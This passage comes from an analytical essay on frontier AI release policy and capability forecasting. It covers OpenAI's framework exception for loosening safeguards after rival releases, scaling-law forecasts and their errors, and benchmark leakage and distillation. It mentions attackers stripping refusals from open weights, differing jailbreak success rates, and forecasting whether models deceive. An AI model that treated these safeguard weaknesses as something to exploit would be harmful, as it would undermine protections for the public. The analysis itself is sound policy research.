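The conditions would prevent OpenAI and a rival from endlessly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because OpenAI's must stay stronger than the rival's. But the least careful developer's safeguards would still determine how weak OpenAI's could become. The condition about overall risk is also a judgement of marginal risk, so if OpenAI applied it again after every rival release, small relaxations could add up, as they do in the example of the five releases.

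Under the framework, rivals' releases can also affect the outcome in a less prominent way, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The passage on that review does not repeat the requirement to announce an adjustment.

OpenAI did not need either provision for gpt-oss, which it had judged to be below High. It would also be hard to use the formal exception to publish the weights of a High model, because OpenAI can hardly show that its safeguards are more protective than another company's if attackers can easily remove the refusals from both companies' models. The exception seems more useful for closed models. For example, if another company released a dangerous open-weight model, OpenAI might use that as a reason to loosen the filters on a hosted model. OpenAI would need tests of the released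 weights to confirm that the other company's model was dangerous enough. A finding from CAISI or AISI could support loosening the filters, or remove the grounds for it if the model turned out to be weaker than advertised.

The exception may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI still applied the framework in *Path to Astra*, where it classed the closed model Astra as Critical for hacking and linked to the April 2025 summary that contains the exception.

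OpenAI's wording doesn't show what other companies allow themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with policies of this kind, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Bengio and colleagues point out that most such commitments are voluntary, and Zhang thinks it is unclear whether they would hold under pressure. Moonshot later aimed not to extend the absolute frontier in hacking. That aim is looser than OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss in one respect, because Moonshot's baseline includes closed models.

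### Why the baseline needs independent tests

The gpt-oss decision shows that findings about a released model can make another company more or less likely to release its own. The strong biology results for Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking made it easier to justify releasing gpt-oss. If those models had scored poorly, gpt-oss would have looked more capable by comparison, and OpenAI would have had a weaker case for release. It might still have gone ahead, because it had also found gpt-oss to be below High.

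Errors in the earlier tests also affect the release decision. If testers fail to bring out a released model's full ability, the next model looks more dangerous by comparison than it is. If the released model's developer trained it on the test questions, its score is too high and the next model looks safer than it is. This second error may have occurred, because gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not online. But Kimi K2 scored about as well as gpt-oss on the Tacit Knowledge questions, which were also unpublished, so leaked questions can't be the whole explanation.

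OpenAI later reused its own finding too, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of fine-tuned models for classifying content. It decided that the earlier worst-case study still applied because it had added no biology or hacking data in training. Relying on what fine-tuned models inherit from the original models is reasonable here, at least for dangerous abilities. OpenAI did retest how safely the new models behaved in chat.

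A developer that wants to publish a model has an incentive to find that its competitors' models are already capable. Independent tests of released models can correct for this bias, but only if the results are ready before the release decision. SecureBio had already finished its analysis when Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so OpenAI ran the comparison with those two models itself.

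## Forecasting later models from the scores of public ones

When OpenAI made its decision about gpt-oss, it compared the model with existing ones. Some researchers have tried the harder task of using existing models' scores to predict those of models that nobody has tested or built yet. Their methods work fairly well for general abilities and for larger versions of a known model. They are less reliable for a new developer's model, and an early 2025 forecast of hacking ability was far too low.

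### From many benchmarks to three measures

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it, usually compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). To fit one, a company trains several models of different sizes in the same way and draws a line through the results. Outsiders can rarely afford to do this. They also can't simply pool models published by different companies, because one company may get much better performance from the same compute than another.

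In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled scores on common benchmarks from about 100 public models, including 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained by much the same recipe, such as Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B. The researchers applied principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many related measures in a few. Three summary measures captured about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. The first is roughly a model's general level, the second gives extra weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

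For a model *m* in family *f*, trained with compute C, the three measures S follow a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f.

The numbers θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. An S-shaped curve then converts the measures into a score Y between 0 and 1 on some harder task:

Y_m ≈ σ(β · S_m + α).

Here σ is the same function CAISI uses in its item response method. The values of β and α depend on the task but not on the family, so models from every company can help estimate them.

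Within one family, the two formulas combine into a single relation between compute and score. For a task that involves unscrambling words, Ruan and colleagues published this version for Llama-2:

ln(Y / (1 − Y)) = 2.00 · log₁₀(C) − 6.11,

with C in units of 10²¹ operations.

| Compute (10²¹ operations) | Right-hand side | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 84 (Llama-2 7B) | 2.00 × 1.924 − 6.11 = −2.26 | 9% |
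| 840 (Llama-2 70B) | 2.00 × 2.924 − 6.11 = −0.26 | 44% |
| 8,400 (an imagined larger model) | 2.00 × 3.924 − 6.11 = 1.74 | 85% |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4. The first increase raises the score by about 35 percentage points and the second by about 41, but a third would raise it by only about 13, because the score is approaching its ceiling.

The formula also works for other families if the forecaster replaces their real compute with a Llama-2 equivalent. Suppose another company's model matches Llama-2 70B on the ordinary benchmarks with a third of the compute. The forecaster enters 840, the amount Llama-2 needed to reach that level, and the predicted score is again 44%.

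### How well the formula predicted stronger models

Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 larger models on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. The predictions matched the larger models' scores well, even when most of the smaller models had scored only slightly above guessing, and were clearly more accurate than predictions from compute alone. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the predictions were accurate, though those for school mathematics without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat inaccurate.

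This is good evidence that different abilities rise together in a regular way, but weaker evidence about forecasting. The researchers predicted GPT-4's score as an agent from weaker models' results and GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, which they could do only once GPT-4 existed. People who test a model after release could still use the method, because a few simple tests on launch day might give a first estimate of a result that takes much more work to measure, such as how far the model would get in a simulated network attack.

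For a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster also has to estimate the scores on simpler benchmarks, using the family's past results and an assumed amount of compute. When Ruan and colleagues predicted from compute within single families, they typically needed at least five models per family. Even then, the predictions for Qwen1.5 and OPT were each accurate on one task and inaccurate on another. A developer that publishes one large model per generation doesn't provide enough data points for this method.

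Old open-weight models are useful for fitting these curves. On school mathematics problems, 12 well-chosen models gave predictions about as accurate as all 47 did, while random selections were much less accurate. The best set included weak models, strong models and models specialised in code. An institute with a new hacking test could therefore run it on a dozen earlier releases and fit a curve instead of getting a single score. This would be harder with closed models, which developers retire and whose compute they seldom disclose.

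The test has to be easy enough for some of the models to make progress. Ruan and colleagues found that their margins of error could widen when very few models in the fit scored better than guessing. Kimi K3 built no complete exploits on ExploitBench, so that result is of little use for forecasting. Points awarded for partial progress can show a trend before any model succeeds.

### Predicting a family that nobody has tested

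Outsiders find it harder to forecast the scores of a model from a developer, or a generation, with no earlier results. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested such forecasts in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, using 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks. A latent variable is a quantity that statisticians cannot observe but can infer from its effects, as an examiner infers ability from marks. The study found that four latent skills were enough to describe the scores: mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning.

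For a model with *s* parameters, trained on *t* tokens of text, each skill θ is

θ = α + β₁ log(s) + β₂ log(t) + β₃ log(s) log(t).

The three β values are the same for all families. The family's own level, α, is the latent variable, and it stands for everything about the recipe that size and quantity of data don't capture. The expected score on a benchmark is then

γ + (1 − γ) · σ(λ · θ + b),

where γ is the score from guessing (25% on a test with four options), λ gives the weight of each skill in that benchmark, and *b* sets how easy it is.

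Cai and colleagues first predicted the scores of large models when smaller models from the same family were in the data, for example Llama 3 70B with Llama 3 8B available. Nearly all of the actual scores fell inside the 95% intervals, although the intervals were wide for two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR. The researchers then removed the test models' whole families from the data and compared their method with simpler ones.

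| What the prediction used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Compute only | 14.2 points |
| Size and amount of training data | 11.0 points |
| The four-skill formula | 7.1 points |
| Sloth, an earlier method based on skills (best version) | 5.9 points |
| Compute plus a separate level for each family | 4.8 points |

The four-skill formula had half the error of compute alone. It did slightly worse than the best version of Sloth, but the difference may be due to chance, and using the best version favors Sloth, since other versions had errors of up to 11.7 points. Surprisingly, the simplest method with a family level did best. This result is hard to interpret because the study doesn't explain where the method got a level for a family that was missing from the data. If the method used some information about that family, the comparison wasn't a fair test of predicting a new one.

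The formula shows why a new family is harder to predict. Cai and colleagues assume that family levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that a benchmark depends on one skill with a weight of 1 and can't be passed by guessing, and that an average family's model of a certain size would score 50% on it. A model of the same size would score 73% if its family were one standard deviation above average, and 27% if its family were one standard deviation below. Testing a smaller member of the family narrows this range, because its score reveals much of the family's level. Without such a test, the forecaster can only assume that the new family is average.

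### A forecast from early 2025 and what happened

Unlike those two studies, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) put a date on its predictions. In February 2025, it forecast how well the best AI agents would do in January 2026 on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified for fixing software bugs, Cybench for hacking, and RE-Bench for machine learning research engineering.

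They compared six methods by pretending to stand at earlier dates and predicting scores that were already known. The best method went from a model's release date to a general ability measure like that of Ruan and colleagues, and from there to the benchmark. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points. A similar method had an error of 9.5 points but needed only public information, so the researchers used that one. It replaces the ability measure with a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one:

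Elo = c · (release date) + d, and score = σ(e · Elo + f).

The release date doesn't cause anything, but it stands in for the growth of compute and the improvement of training methods over time.

Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The lower one assumed a simple program around the model, and the higher one assumed the best public set-up. The set-up can make a large difference to the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple program and 62.2% with the best public set-up. The table compares the higher forecasts with the outcomes.

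| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | March 2026 (95% range: October 2025 to September 2027) | By July 2026 |
| Cybench, January 2026 | 66% | 89% (Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 of the 40 puzzles) |
| Cybench reaches 90% | December 2026 (95% range: April 2026 to April 2029) | February 2026 |

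The software forecast was good. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reports the 80.9%, the best score when the model came out in November 2025, which makes the forecast six points too high. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, lists only 76.8% for the same model, which would make it ten points too high. Either error is close to what the researchers' own checks had suggested, even though the forecast was for nearly a year ahead and some of those checks covered only about two months. Kaliaperumal also gives 85.1% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and 95% for Claude Fable 5 in July, so the best models passed 90% within a few months of the predicted date.

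The hacking forecast failed badly. The 89% comes from *Cybench*, a web page that presents Anthropic's results on the benchmark. Anthropic left out five puzzles because of limits in its test system, but Opus 4.5 would have scored about 78% overall even if it had failed all five. CAISI had also measured 73.5% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so a model had beaten the January forecast with months to spare. The page gives 100% on the 35 puzzles for Opus 4.6, whose system card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dates from February 2026. That is ten months before the central forecast for 90% and about two months before the start of the range that was supposed to contain the date with 95% probability. (If Opus 4.6 had failed all five missing puzzles, it would have scored 87.5%, just short of the mark.)

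The lower forecasts of 54% for SWE-bench Verified and 55% for Cybench also look too cautious. GPT-5 beat both in CAISI's tests, though with a different set-up. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, with a range from August 2025 to May 2033. The wide range reflects the uncertainty, but a government could hardly use it for planning.

The difference between the two benchmarks may be due to how much effort had gone into each. Many teams had competed to get the best out of models on SWE-bench Verified, so the forecast started from scores close to what the models could do. Few had tried as hard on Cybench, as Pimpale and colleagues noted. If the early scores understated the models' ability, the curve started too low. Evaluators who test a released model with little effort may therefore cause errors in later forecasts as well as in their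 own findings.

These forecasts were for the best models of any kind. To apply them to open-weight models, a reader would also have had to estimate how far those models lagged behind the best ones, and that estimate would have had its own errors. In late 2025, the best closed models had already passed 66% on Cybench, while Kimi K2 Thinking was still far below that score.

### Training that the formulas leave out

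Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because companies had changed how they trained models. Most of their data came from a period when models improved mainly through larger first-stage training. OpenAI's o1 had just shown that developers could also improve models by training them to reason for longer before answering, which a curve fitted to the earlier period doesn't account for. The Cybench result is consistent with the warning, but progress on SWE-bench Verified was slightly slower than forecast.

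GLM-5.3 shows the same gap in the formulas more clearly, because by Z.ai's account all of its gains over GLM-5.2 came from later training. A forecaster who entered only model size and first-stage training data would have had the same inputs for both models and so predicted the same scores. Cai and colleagues avoid this mistake only by treating fine-tuned models as new families, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. Under that rule, many successors of open-weight models count as new families even when the developer has reused the weights.

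A forecaster could try to add the missing compute to the formula, but companies often don't publish it. Ruan and colleagues left out the data used for instruction training because it was usually a small part of the total, which was reasonable in 2024. Two years later, Cursor used far more compute in its later training for Composer 2.5 than had gone into the base model. Developers of most leading closed models don't disclose even the compute for the first stage of training, so Pimpale and colleagues used release dates instead. A date is always available, but two models released on the same day get the same forecast, even if one company used ten times as much compute as the other.

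Sudden jumps cause trouble for any method based on past trends, so AISI's caution about its measured lag applies equally to a fitted curve.

### Saturated and leaked benchmarks

A benchmark stops being useful for forecasting when most models get nearly everything right. If score rises with ability along an S-shaped curve, the error in the estimated ability is roughly the error in the score divided by p(1 − p), where *p* is the score. An error of one percentage point therefore shifts the estimate by 0.04 units at a score of 50%, but by 0.34 units at 97%. As a result, a few faulty questions can produce small differences between top models.

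Kaliaperumal estimates that GLUE, a language benchmark from 2018, distinguished well between models for about two years, and that MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did so for about four. SWE-bench Verified looked likely to last two years. By July 2026, four models scored between 93.4% and 97% on it, and the lowest of the four was the open-weight Kimi K3. Kaliaperumal takes K3's results as a sign that the gap between open and closed models had nearly closed. A saturated benchmark is weak evidence for that, because it leaves the best models almost no room to score higher than the others. Forecasters can switch to a harder benchmark, but it will have no history, and older models may all score close to zero on it.

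Leaked questions distort a forecast differently. If a developer has trained a model on the common benchmarks, the model looks generally more able than it is, so the formula predicts too high a score on the harder task. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for this.

A benchmark score can overstate a model's general ability even if the developer never saw the questions. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. Kaliaperumal reports that much of this advantage disappeared on Witness, a separate set of puzzles, where Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Training on similar puzzles would explain the difference. A forecaster who estimated the model's general reasoning from its ARC-AGI-3 score would have expected a clear lead on Witness. Private tests like CAISI's PortBench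 help to detect such cases, but forecasters need results from the same private test for many models over several years.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs, breaks the link between compute and ability, because the new model benefits from the stronger model's training but the formula includes only the compute used to train the new model. For example, in the data of Ruan and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-1.5, which was trained on text generated by other models, scored 43.9% on MMLU, while Llama-2 7B scored 43.8% after using about 72 times as much compute. The researchers say Phi probably looks so efficient because they did not count the compute used to generate its training text.

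Phi-1.5's performance was also uneven. It scored 34% on a programming test, compared with 13% for Llama-2 7B, but only 51% on a multilingual language test, close to guessing, compared with 75% for Llama-2 7B. A model trained on selected outputs can be strong in the subjects those outputs cover and weak elsewhere, so its scores on common benchmarks are a poor guide to its performance on other tasks.

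The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as the reason for K3's uneven scores. Part of its reasoning is that AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards off. They therefore measured hacking abilities that the public can barely access, and Moonshot could hardly have distilled those abilities from Claude's public service.

The distillation explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is the pattern of scores and an accusation by a US official, and other causes could produce the same pattern. Kaliaperumal describes Moonshot as openly training for the standard agent benchmarks, which would raise K3's general scores more than its hacking scores even without distillation. Claude Opus 5 has a similar profile. Thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model rivals Anthropic's stronger models on many tasks but is weaker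 at offensive hacking, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Forecasting from general scores would have overestimated the hacking ability of both K3 and Opus 5.

The cause of a model's score is more useful for forecasting than the score itself. A weakness that comes from filtered answers can disappear quickly, so later progress need not follow the earlier trend. If a developer gets most of its gains from distillation, its lag behind closed models depends partly on how soon it can collect the stronger model's answers, and better blocking by the closed developer could lengthen that lag. Outsiders would need to know how much of the training data came from another model, which developers have good reason not to disclose.

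### Safeguards and unwanted behaviour

The studies by Ruan and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Pimpale and colleagues forecast models' abilities. They don't forecast how often a model will refuse harmful requests, how well its refusals will withstand jailbreaks, or whether it will deceive people, so their error figures don't apply to such forecasts.

The nearest thing in their data is TruthfulQA, a benchmark that checks whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Scores fell with model size in the Pythia family, from 48% for the smallest model to 33% for the largest, but rose in the Qwen1.5 family, from 38% to 60%. Someone who had studied only Pythia would have expected larger Qwen models to be less truthful. When Cai and colleagues left out whole families and predicted their TruthfulQA scores from compute alone, the average error was 13.1 points. Adding a family level reduced it to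 4.1 points, though it is again uncertain where that level came from.

Instruction following is another useful comparison because developers teach much of it late in training, as they do refusals. Of the four skills in the same study, it had the weakest overall relation to model size and amount of data. Refusals probably depend even less on size and data. In CAISI's 2025 tests, a jailbreak worked much more often on DeepSeek's models than on the American models, and a few months' lag in ability can't explain the size of the difference.

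A forecast of refusals would therefore have to rely mainly on the developer's past behaviour. The simplest forecast is that the next model will refuse about as often as the last one. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found stability within model families, which gives this some support. Checking it properly would require testing many generations of models with the same requests and jailbreaks.

Rare unwanted behaviour would be harder still to forecast with these methods. If no model in the data shows the behaviour in any test run, a curve fitted to the results can't be used to predict when it will begin to appear. More runs, or tests that detect milder forms of the behaviour, would give the forecaster nonzero rates to fit.
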